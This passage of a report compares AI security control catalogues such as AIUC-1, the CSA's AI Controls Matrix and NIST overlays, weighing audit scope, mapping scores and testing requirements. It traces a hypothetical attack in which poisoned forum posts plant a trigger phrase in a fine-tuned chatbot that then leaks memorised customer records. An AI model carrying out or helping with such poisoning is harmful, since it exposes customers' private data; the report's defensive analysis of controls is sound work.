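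B001 appears to be mandatory. In its response, AIUC marks several other requirements as optional, such as C007 on human review of risky output, but not this one.

The evidence is a record of adversarial testing, which AIUC numbers B001.1. The testing must happen every quarter, whereas NIST and the SL5 Task Force left the interval for exfiltration tests blank. AIUC-1 also requires third parties to test for harmful output, and for output outside the product's intended scope, at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

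Testing at a fixed interval suits attacks that change within months. It is less helpful against a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. They can more easily test for poisoning that happens after training, for example by planting false instructions in a document the agent retrieves.

AIUC's response includes a worked example that shows how tests fit with other evidence. The risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. Under D003, the auditor looks for:

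- settings that allow only authorised tools and check how the agent uses them (D003.1)
- limits on the number or size of transactions (D003.2)
- records of the agent's calls to tools (D003.3)
- human approval of sensitive actions, if the company has chosen this supplemental control (D003.4)

Under D004, a tester then tries to make the agent act without authority, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. The auditor can therefore compare a refund limit in the settings with what happens when someone tries to exceed it. Most of the other catalogues would let an assessor check the settings without testing them.

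In AIUC's example, the report also records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The bank that uses the agent, rather than the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable. A buyer needs to read the report because the certificate doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or what the tester counted as a pass.

### What AIUC-1 leaves out

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has compared its AI Controls Matrix, which includes a full set of general cloud security controls, with the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1. Bregkou reports the results for the matrix's 247 controls.

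| Coverage in AIUC-1 | AICM controls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 70 | 28% |
| Partial | 73 | 30% |
| None: general controls left out on purpose | 97 | 39% |
| None: AI-specific controls | 7 | 3% |

The 97 general controls cover matters such as physical security, staff, laptops and other endpoints, business continuity and moving data between providers. AIUC expects the companion schemes to deal with them.

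Bregkou names five of the seven AI-specific controls:

- AIS-15 requires mechanisms that help a model distinguish instructions from data.
- MDS-13 requires model files in a format that is safe to load.
- DSP-24 requires training data that is relevant to the model's purpose.
- SEF-04 covers testing the response to AI incidents.
- STA-09 requires a list of a service's components.

The omissions are less serious than they may sound. AIUC-1 has no equivalent of AIS-15, but it addresses prompt injection through testing and input filters. STA-09 is also in the CSA's ordinary cloud catalogue. The missing incident test matters more because, although AIUC-1 requires plans for AI failures, a company that never rehearses its plan may find during a real incident that nobody knows how to switch the agent off.

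The 73 partial matches probably matter more than the seven gaps. AIUC-1 fully covers fewer than half of the 150 controls that remain after excluding the 97 deliberate omissions. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate would still need to do more work on most of the others to meet the CSA's matrix.

These figures come from a rival catalogue's publisher, which benefits if its matrix looks more complete. The comparison also checks only whether AIUC-1 covers the matrix's controls, so it leaves out anything AIUC-1 adds. For instance, a company could meet a control in the matrix with a yearly test and still fall short of AIUC-1, which requires a quarterly one.

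However, the CSA is also a partner. Sensiba lists it among the organisations that helped develop AIUC-1, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in its STAR registry. An earlier draft of the comparison, the CSA's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, was meant to help companies with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix as well. The CSA rates the two catalogues' alignment as "high" despite the low figure for full coverage, because it discounts the deliberate omissions.

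### A model server that neither auditor examines

A catalogue of AI controls gives complete protection only if the companion certificates cover the same system. They may not, because the audited company defines the scope of its SOC 2 report (*Volume II · SOC 2 · Edition 2026.1*, 2026). Security is always included, but the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality and privacy. It also sets the boundaries of its ISO 27001 certificate.

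Suppose a company sells an agent that answers customers' questions about their invoices. Its SOC 2 report covers the web application and the customer database, which run in the company's main cloud account. To save money, the machine learning team moves the model to a rented server, which it manages from its own laptops. Nobody adds the server or the laptops to the scope of the SOC 2 audit.

The AIUC-1 auditor checks the agent's prompts, permissions and logs, but treats the server and laptops as general IT that SOC 2 covers. AIUC's testers attack the agent through its ordinary interface, and the agent resists the attacks well. An intruder then infects one of the laptops, logs in to the server and reads customers' invoices as the model processes them. The company has a clean SOC 2 report and a valid AIUC-1 certificate, but neither auditor looked at the machine where the breach happened.

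Applying AIUC-1 could catch part of this. According to aiuc1.pages.dev, B008 calls for vulnerability scans, integrity checks on the model and minimal containers (stripped-down software packages for running the model). An auditor who applied B008 to the rented server would at least learn that the server existed. But scanning the server would not reveal an infected laptop, and Bregkou says endpoint protection is among the subjects that AIUC-1 leaves to others.

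A buyer can look for the gap by asking for the scope of both audits and checking whether each includes the model server. AIUC similarly told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled, and that an assessment should identify the system it covers.

NIST's overlays are less prone to this problem. An agency applies the baseline and the overlay to the same system and records both in one security plan, so a server inside the system's boundary is subject to both.

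In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that created SOC 2, launched a combined assurance for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It should make gaps easier to spot, provided that the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 parts cover the same systems.

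### Why separate the controls at all

The split saves work for companies that already have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Their auditors have reviewed the locks, background checks and backups, and a second auditor would learn little by reviewing them again. The 97 controls that AIUC leaves out are a rough measure of the work saved. The AIUC-1 auditor can spend that time on the agent, an area in which general security auditors may have little experience.

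AIUC-1 still covers access control, logging and approval of changes, which are ordinary subjects for a security audit. A company could reuse some of its audit evidence, but would have to show that the evidence applied to the agent.

A short, separate standard is also easier to revise. AIUC can add a requirement for a new attack on agents without reopening rules on physical safety, and organisations that don't use agents can ignore the change. SP 800-53 has had only smaller updates since 2020, while language models have become common and agents have begun to act on their output.

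Because AIUC-1 is revised often, two products certified in different quarters may have met different requirements. Mappings also go out of date. The CSA published its comparison with the second-quarter version on 14 July 2026, one day before AIUC's next release. AIUC suggests that assurance records identify the version of the criteria, which would at least let buyers see when two certificates differ.

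### The publisher's interests

AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, but its statement doesn't mention that it also sells insurance. When the company launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification for AI agents, and VentureBeat described a business that combined insurance with standards and audits. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the audit firm Schellman, presents the link to insurance through Lloyd's of London as changing the incentives.

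The insurance could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer that pays when a certified agent causes harm has a reason to refuse certificates to dangerous products. The strength of that reason depends on how AIUC and the insurers at Lloyd's split the loss. AIUC also gains from certifying more products, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

Outside auditors provide some check on this, but AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests and decides whether to issue the certificate. It is independent of the companies whose agents it tests, but it benefits when more agents pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats the standard's governance as one factor in how much weight a certificate will carry. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's own tests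 missed a type of attack, every product it had certified could be vulnerable to it.

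## One attack traced through eight catalogues

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. It downloads an openly available language model and fine-tunes it on customer records and on thousands of web pages about its products. An attacker guesses that the company collects forum posts, and publishes some that place an odd phrase just before text laid out like a customer record. The company's software copies the posts into the training set, and the model learns that a record should follow the phrase. Months later the attacker types the phrase into the chatbot and receives the details of real customers, which the model memorised during fine-tuning.

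The example is hypothetical, and the attack's success would depend on how much the model had memorised. It is a useful test of the catalogues because the attacker needs only a public forum and a chat window open to every customer, and never breaks into anything.

Some of the risk exists before the attack begins. Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive once sensitive information has changed it, because someone may be able to extract that information with prompts. They also point out that the rule against moving sensitive information into a less protected environment conflicts with how software teams usually work, which is to build in such an environment and then promote the result to production. If the company fine-tunes on live customer records in its development environment, it has already broken that rule.

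### The controls side by side

The table lists the main controls for this attack. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), Google and ETSI assign controls to roles, so the owners in those rows are fairly clear. In the other rows, the owner listed is whoever would normally do the work. NIST has not yet tailored any controls to generative AI, so its row uses the examples for predictive AI.

| Catalogue | Controls | Family or group | Likely owner | Evidence for an assessor |
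|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | Network boundary (SC-7), data in transit (SC-8), actions without a login (AC-14), least functionality (CM-7), monitoring (SI-4), input validation (SI-10); for data suppliers, SR-1, SR-4, SR-5, SR-9 and AT-3 | SC, AC, CM, SI, SR, AT | System owner, with the network and purchasing teams | Interview answers; results of test cases with answers from humans |
| NIST's overlays | Least privilege (AC-6), scanning (RA-5), real-time analysis (SI-4(2)), quality metrics (SA-15(1)) | AC, RA, SI, SA | Security team and model developers | Permissions of each training program; scans after retraining; test results |
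| SL5 Standard | Staging area (AC-4), human review (AC-4(9)), screening for adversarial content (AC-4(15)), detection (SI-3, SI-3(10)) | AC, SI | Team that admits outside data | Records of screened and quarantined files; detector version for each dataset |
| AI Controls Matrix (AICM) | Provenance (DSP-20), poisoning (DSP-21), integrity (DSP-23), relevance (DSP-24), training pipeline (MDS-01), model scanning (MDS-02), attack analysis (MDS-06) | Data Security and Privacy; Model Security | Model provider | Checks on sources; limits on who can change datasets; searches for anomalies; adversarial tests |
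| OWASP AI Exchange and Google SAIF | Exchange: SEGREGATE DATA, DATA MINIMIZE, LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE. SAIF: data sanitisation, inventory, access, integrity, secure tools | Exchange: development-time threats, general controls. SAIF: data, infrastructure | AI engineers and security team; model creator | Access lists, sanitisation records and model permissions (neither catalogue sets out audit evidence) |
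| EN 304 223 | Provisions on assets, development environments, public training data, testing and logs | Development and maintenance stages | Developer, data custodian and operator | Inventory; record of where public data came from; test results; logs |
| AIUC-1 | Adversarial testing (B001), model integrity (B008), logging (E015) | Security; Accountability | Company that sells the product, with an outside tester | Quarterly test report; integrity checks; logs |

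By fine-tuning a model it didn't build, the company takes on the duties of a model provider under the AICM, a model creator under SAIF and a developer under EN 304 223. If it had hired a supplier to do the fine-tuning, it could have been an AI customer instead, and the supplier would have had to look for the same poisoned posts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* give the customer role its own guidance in all 18 domains.

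### What access control cannot stop

All eight catalogues limit access in some form to the data, the model or the systems around them. These limits protect the customer records, which an employee or intruder could otherwise edit to poison the model. They do nothing about the forum posts, because the company's own software had permission to fetch them.

To defend against the posts, the company has to know its sources, screen what it collects and test the finished model. The AICM, EN 304 223 and SAFE-AI all call for a record of where training data came from. Such a record would not have kept the posts out, because it would have correctly listed the forum as their source. It helps if someone later reports the forum as a source of poisoned data. To find the posts, though, the company would need page addresses and dates, and ETSI recommends recording these but does not require it.

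An assessor using SAFE-AI could easily miss the controls on data sources. The data poisoning row has six controls, none of which concerns the origin of the data. Provenance (SR-4) is in a separate row on the training data supply chain. That row refers to the data poisoning row, but the data poisoning row refers only to a row on AI bias. Together with the row on backdoors, these rows contain 25 different controls from ten families. NIST's eleven worked examples have a similar gap, since none deals mainly with the origin of training data.

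The SL5 Standard has the most demanding screening requirement, which would hold the posts in a separate staging area until a detector had examined them. The AICM calls for automated searches for anomalies, SAIF for sanitised training data, and SAFE-AI for input validation. A simple filter might catch this attack, because customer records don't belong in forum posts and software can search for account numbers, but an attacker who expected the filter could disguise the format. Kressel and colleagues add that the trusted data a company uses for comparison may be incomplete or unrepresentative, which would make screening against it ineffective.

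The catalogues are weakest on testing the finished model. The AICM, NIST's outline and AIUC-1 each have a control that could include tests for backdoors, but none requires testers to search for triggers they don't already know. Most of ETSI's testing provisions are only recommendations, and the SL5 draft has no test of this kind for a finished model. In this example, a tester without the trigger could still find the underlying problem, that the model has memorised customers' records, if ordinary prompts can make it reproduce one.

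The best protection may be to leave the customer records out of training, so that a backdoor would have no memorised records to reveal. The chatbot could instead look up the logged-in customer's record. OWASP's DATA MINIMIZE and SI-12(1) in SP 800-53 would both lead the company towards this design. Neither is specific to poisoning, so a company that looked only at the controls listed for that attack might not consider them.

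### Finding and removing the poison

Suppose a customer complains that strangers know her address. The AICM requires a log of the model's inputs and outputs, and AIUC-1 requires a log of an agent's activity. An investigator could search such a log for her address and find the phrase that produced it. Without a log, the company might never connect the leak to the chatbot.

The company would then have to remove the posts and fine-tune a clean copy of the original model. A backup would help only if it was made before the posts entered the training set. SAFE-AI lists backups for both models and data, and Kressel and colleagues warn that backups are harder to provide for AI than for other software because of the volume of data. The most useful records at this point are the dates that ETSI recommends and the SL5 Standard's record of which detector screened each dataset.

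SAFE-AI, NIST's outline and the SL5 draft leave incident response to the organisation's ordinary baseline. The response plan in that baseline may cover stolen passwords and infected laptops but not a model that needs retraining. EN 304 223 requires an incident plan, AIUC-1 requires a plan for AI failures, and the AICM has a control on model failure as well as a domain for incidents. SAIF has only one sentence on incident response, which would give the company little help.

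Mappings of the same attack to the same catalogue also differ widely. SAFE-AI, NIST, the SL5 Task Force and Open Security Architecture, an open-source project that publishes mappings, have each matched data poisoning to controls in SP 800-53. No control appears on all four lists. They come closest on system monitoring, where SAFE-AI lists SI-4 for data poisoning and NIST lists its enhancement SI-4(2). This disagreement is a reason to doubt that a published mapping can show how well one catalogue covers another.

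### Who scored SP 800-53 against the AICM

Open Security Architecture has scored how well SP 800-53 covers each of the 243 controls in version 1.0.3 of the AICM. The average score is 74.4%.

| Score | Coverage band | AICM controls | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | Full | 37 | 15% |
| 65% to 84% | Substantial | 161 | 66% |
| 40% to 64% | Partial | 43 | 18% |
| Below 40% | Weak | 2 | 1% |

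The scores are the project's own judgement. Lethaby, a co-founder of the project, describes the percentages in *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* as an informed professional assessment rather than "mechanical scores". Neither his announcement nor the AICM analysis names the scorers. The announcement came before the AICM was added to the collection, but the method is the same. The scorers compare the purpose of each NIST control with the intent of the other framework's requirement, write a short rationale and describe what is missing.

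The project acknowledges some of the limits. Open Security Architecture's *Framework Mappings* warns that the mappings are not legal advice or a substitute for an organisation's own analysis, and asks that qualified assessors validate the coverage scores before anyone relies on them in an audit. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises peer review for its security patterns, which are reusable designs. It also promises to validate the project's data against a schema, which would catch a missing field but not a bad judgement.

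### Whether the weak scores are the AI controls

The totals don't show which two controls are weakly covered, but the low scores are probably concentrated among the AI-specific ones. Open Security Architecture also scores SP 800-53 against the CSA's ordinary cloud catalogue, and gives an average of 78% for its 197 controls. If those controls had the same scores in both analyses, the 46 others in the AICM would have to average about 59%, which is in the partial band, to bring the overall figure down to 74.4%.

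This arithmetic is rough, because the scorers also describe AI-related gaps in controls that both catalogues share. For example, they say the control on automatic screen locks needs to be extended to workstations with access to models and training data. Gaps like this may have lowered the scores of the shared controls too.

The written notes show the same pattern. In seventeen of them, the scorers state outright that NIST lacks something or does not address it. Fifteen of the seventeen concern controls that the CSA added for AI, and six are in the model domain. At least one of these statements is wrong. The note on privacy technologies (DSP-22) lists differential privacy among the techniques that NIST does not address, but SP 800-53 covers it in SI-19(6).

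A larger problem is that many of the notes on AI controls don't fit the controls they are attached to. DSP-21 covers preventing and detecting data poisoning, but the scorers match it to controls on personal information policy (PT-1), information management (SI-12) and risk assessment (RA-3), and describe the gap as one in synthetic data governance. The note for AIS-15, the control on distinguishing instructions from data, is about responsible development. The note for MDS-13, the control on safe file formats, is about measuring model risk. Of the thirteen notes in the model domain, only the one for MDS-12, on openly available models, clearly fits its control's title.

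The notes seem to belong to a different list of controls. The scores may too, in which case the number beside "data poisoning" measures how well SP 800-53 covers something else. The analysis is therefore least reliable for the AI controls, which are what readers are most likely to consult it for. The company in the example would do better to ignore the score and start with the controls that SAFE-AI and the SL5 Task Force chose, which at least concern incoming data.

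### How the AICM compares with four other frameworks

The CSA has itself compared version 1.1 of the matrix with other frameworks, and Bregkou reports results for four besides AIUC-1. Two are AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The other two are the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the CSA combined with NIST's companion document on generative AI (AI 600-1).

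| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

Like the AIUC-1 mapping, these figures apply in one direction only. The AI Act's 20% means the Act fully covers a fifth of the matrix. The figure doesn't measure how much of the Act a company would satisfy by implementing the matrix.

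Bregkou attributes the close match with AIC4 to a shared design, since both extend cloud security controls to AI. Much of the 85% may therefore be ordinary cloud security. The low figures for the AI Act and NIST's framework mostly reflect a difference in purpose. Bregkou considers these large gaps natural, because neither document sets out controls for data centres, encryption keys or laptops.

The result for ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to explain. Bregkou describes it as a management standard with high-level objectives, but only five of the matrix's controls have no counterpart in it. Those controls include details such as cabling and screen locks. NIST's framework is also high-level, yet 110 controls have no counterpart there. A broad requirement can match almost anything if the mapper reads it generously, and the CSA seems to have read ISO's requirements more generously than NIST's.

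### OWASP's crosswalk of 51 vulnerabilities

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, starts with 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI and links them to controls in 25 frameworks. The vulnerabilities come from four OWASP lists, and the frameworks include documents from NIST and ISO, the EU AI Act and MITRE's ATLAS. OWASP intends the crosswalk to help organisations find the controls for a particular risk, look for gaps in their coverage and turn its advice into a compliance programme.

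Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, created the project. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version, which had 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: ten for language model applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security. That version had one file for each pairing of a list with a framework. The file for FedRAMP sorts controls into eleven of the SP 800-53 families, and another file covers AIUC-1. A security team can therefore start from one vulnerability and look up the matching requirements in each catalogue that its customers ask about.

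This is the right starting point for the company with the poisoned chatbot, because the company knows what it is worried about and needs to find the controls. The data is also available in machine-readable form, which makes it easier to update than a spreadsheet. The earlier version had a weekly check for changes in its sources.

The project also had a web page that was meant to score an organisation's coverage in sixty seconds. Users ticked the frameworks their organisation had implemented, and the page displayed the gaps. The score is reliable only if the organisation has implemented each framework properly and the controls work. Users could upload security tool results as a check, and these would be a much better guide to whether the chatbot leaked customer records.

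### Why a mapping percentage does not measure security

A mapping compares one text with another. If SI-10 in SP 800-53 fully matched a requirement to screen training data, the score would be 100% even if no available filter could recognise a poisoned post, and it would not change if a company switched its filter off.

The percentage also depends on how the mapper counts. Open Security Architecture's 74.4% is an average of partial scores. SP 800-53 covers 15% of the AICM if only the controls in Open Security Architecture's "full" band count, and 81% if the "substantial" ones count too. A vendor could honestly cite whichever figure suited its argument. These figures also can't be compared with the CSA's, because the CSA puts each control into one of three categories without scoring it.

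The result of a comparison also depends on who makes it. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the technology company Cisco, rates several frameworks on seven dimensions. Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" on all seven. None of the others, which include MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, gets more than one. This was close to inevitable, because Cisco chose the dimensions and several of them are the design principles of its own framework.

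Even disinterested experts will disagree, because it is often unclear whether one control covers another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* proposes a way to measure their disagreement. Several analysts map the same sample of perhaps 20 or 30 controls, and the checker calculates kappa, a statistic that is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The CSA intends this for mappings made by language models, which it says should agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but the same check would suit mappings made by people. Neither Bregkou nor Open Security Architecture reports a kappa, so readers don't know whether a second team would have arrived at 74% or 60%.

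Finally, every control has the same weight. In the AICM, preventing data poisoning counts for as much as protecting cables. A company that implemented 246 of the 247 controls would score 99.6%, and if the missing one was DSP-21, the forum posts could still get through. The right weights depend on the system. A company that trains only on its own well-guarded data could reasonably give DSP-21 less weight than one that collects web pages.

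A mapping can still help a company with an established SP 800-53 programme find the AICM requirements it should already have evidence for. Where the written gaps are accurate, the company can also use them to see what else to check. It needs to read the individual entries to do this, and the average does not help.

### No evidence yet on outcomes

No published study appears to link the choice of catalogue, or the way it groups controls, to fewer AI security incidents or better audits. The arguments for grouping controls by family, threat, component or lifecycle stage are based on experience and on plausible accounts of how engineers and auditors work.

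The claims that come closest are about time. Lethaby says that mapping one control to several frameworks at once can cut the time needed to prepare audit evidence from weeks to days. This is believable for a bank that answers to three regulators, but he gives it as an illustration, without measurements, and it concerns the effort an audit takes rather than the audit's quality.

Incident data would be hard to use for comparing catalogues. Guilherme Junior's earlier version of the crosswalk included 50 incidents, some real and some demonstrated by researchers, each linked to OWASP's vulnerabilities and to the layers of the system involved. A researcher would also need to know which catalogue each victim followed, how fully it did so, and how many similar companies had no incident. Companies that choose a demanding catalogue probably also differ from others in budget and staff. A poisoned model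 can go unnoticed for years, so a company with better logging might report more incidents than a careless one.

Audits would be easier to study. A researcher could build a test system like the chatbot, plant known flaws in it, including some poisoned posts, and randomly assign auditors of similar experience to different catalogues. Comparing the flaws each team found and the hours it took would show whether the way controls are grouped made a difference. The experiment would need only a few dozen auditors and a disposable test system.
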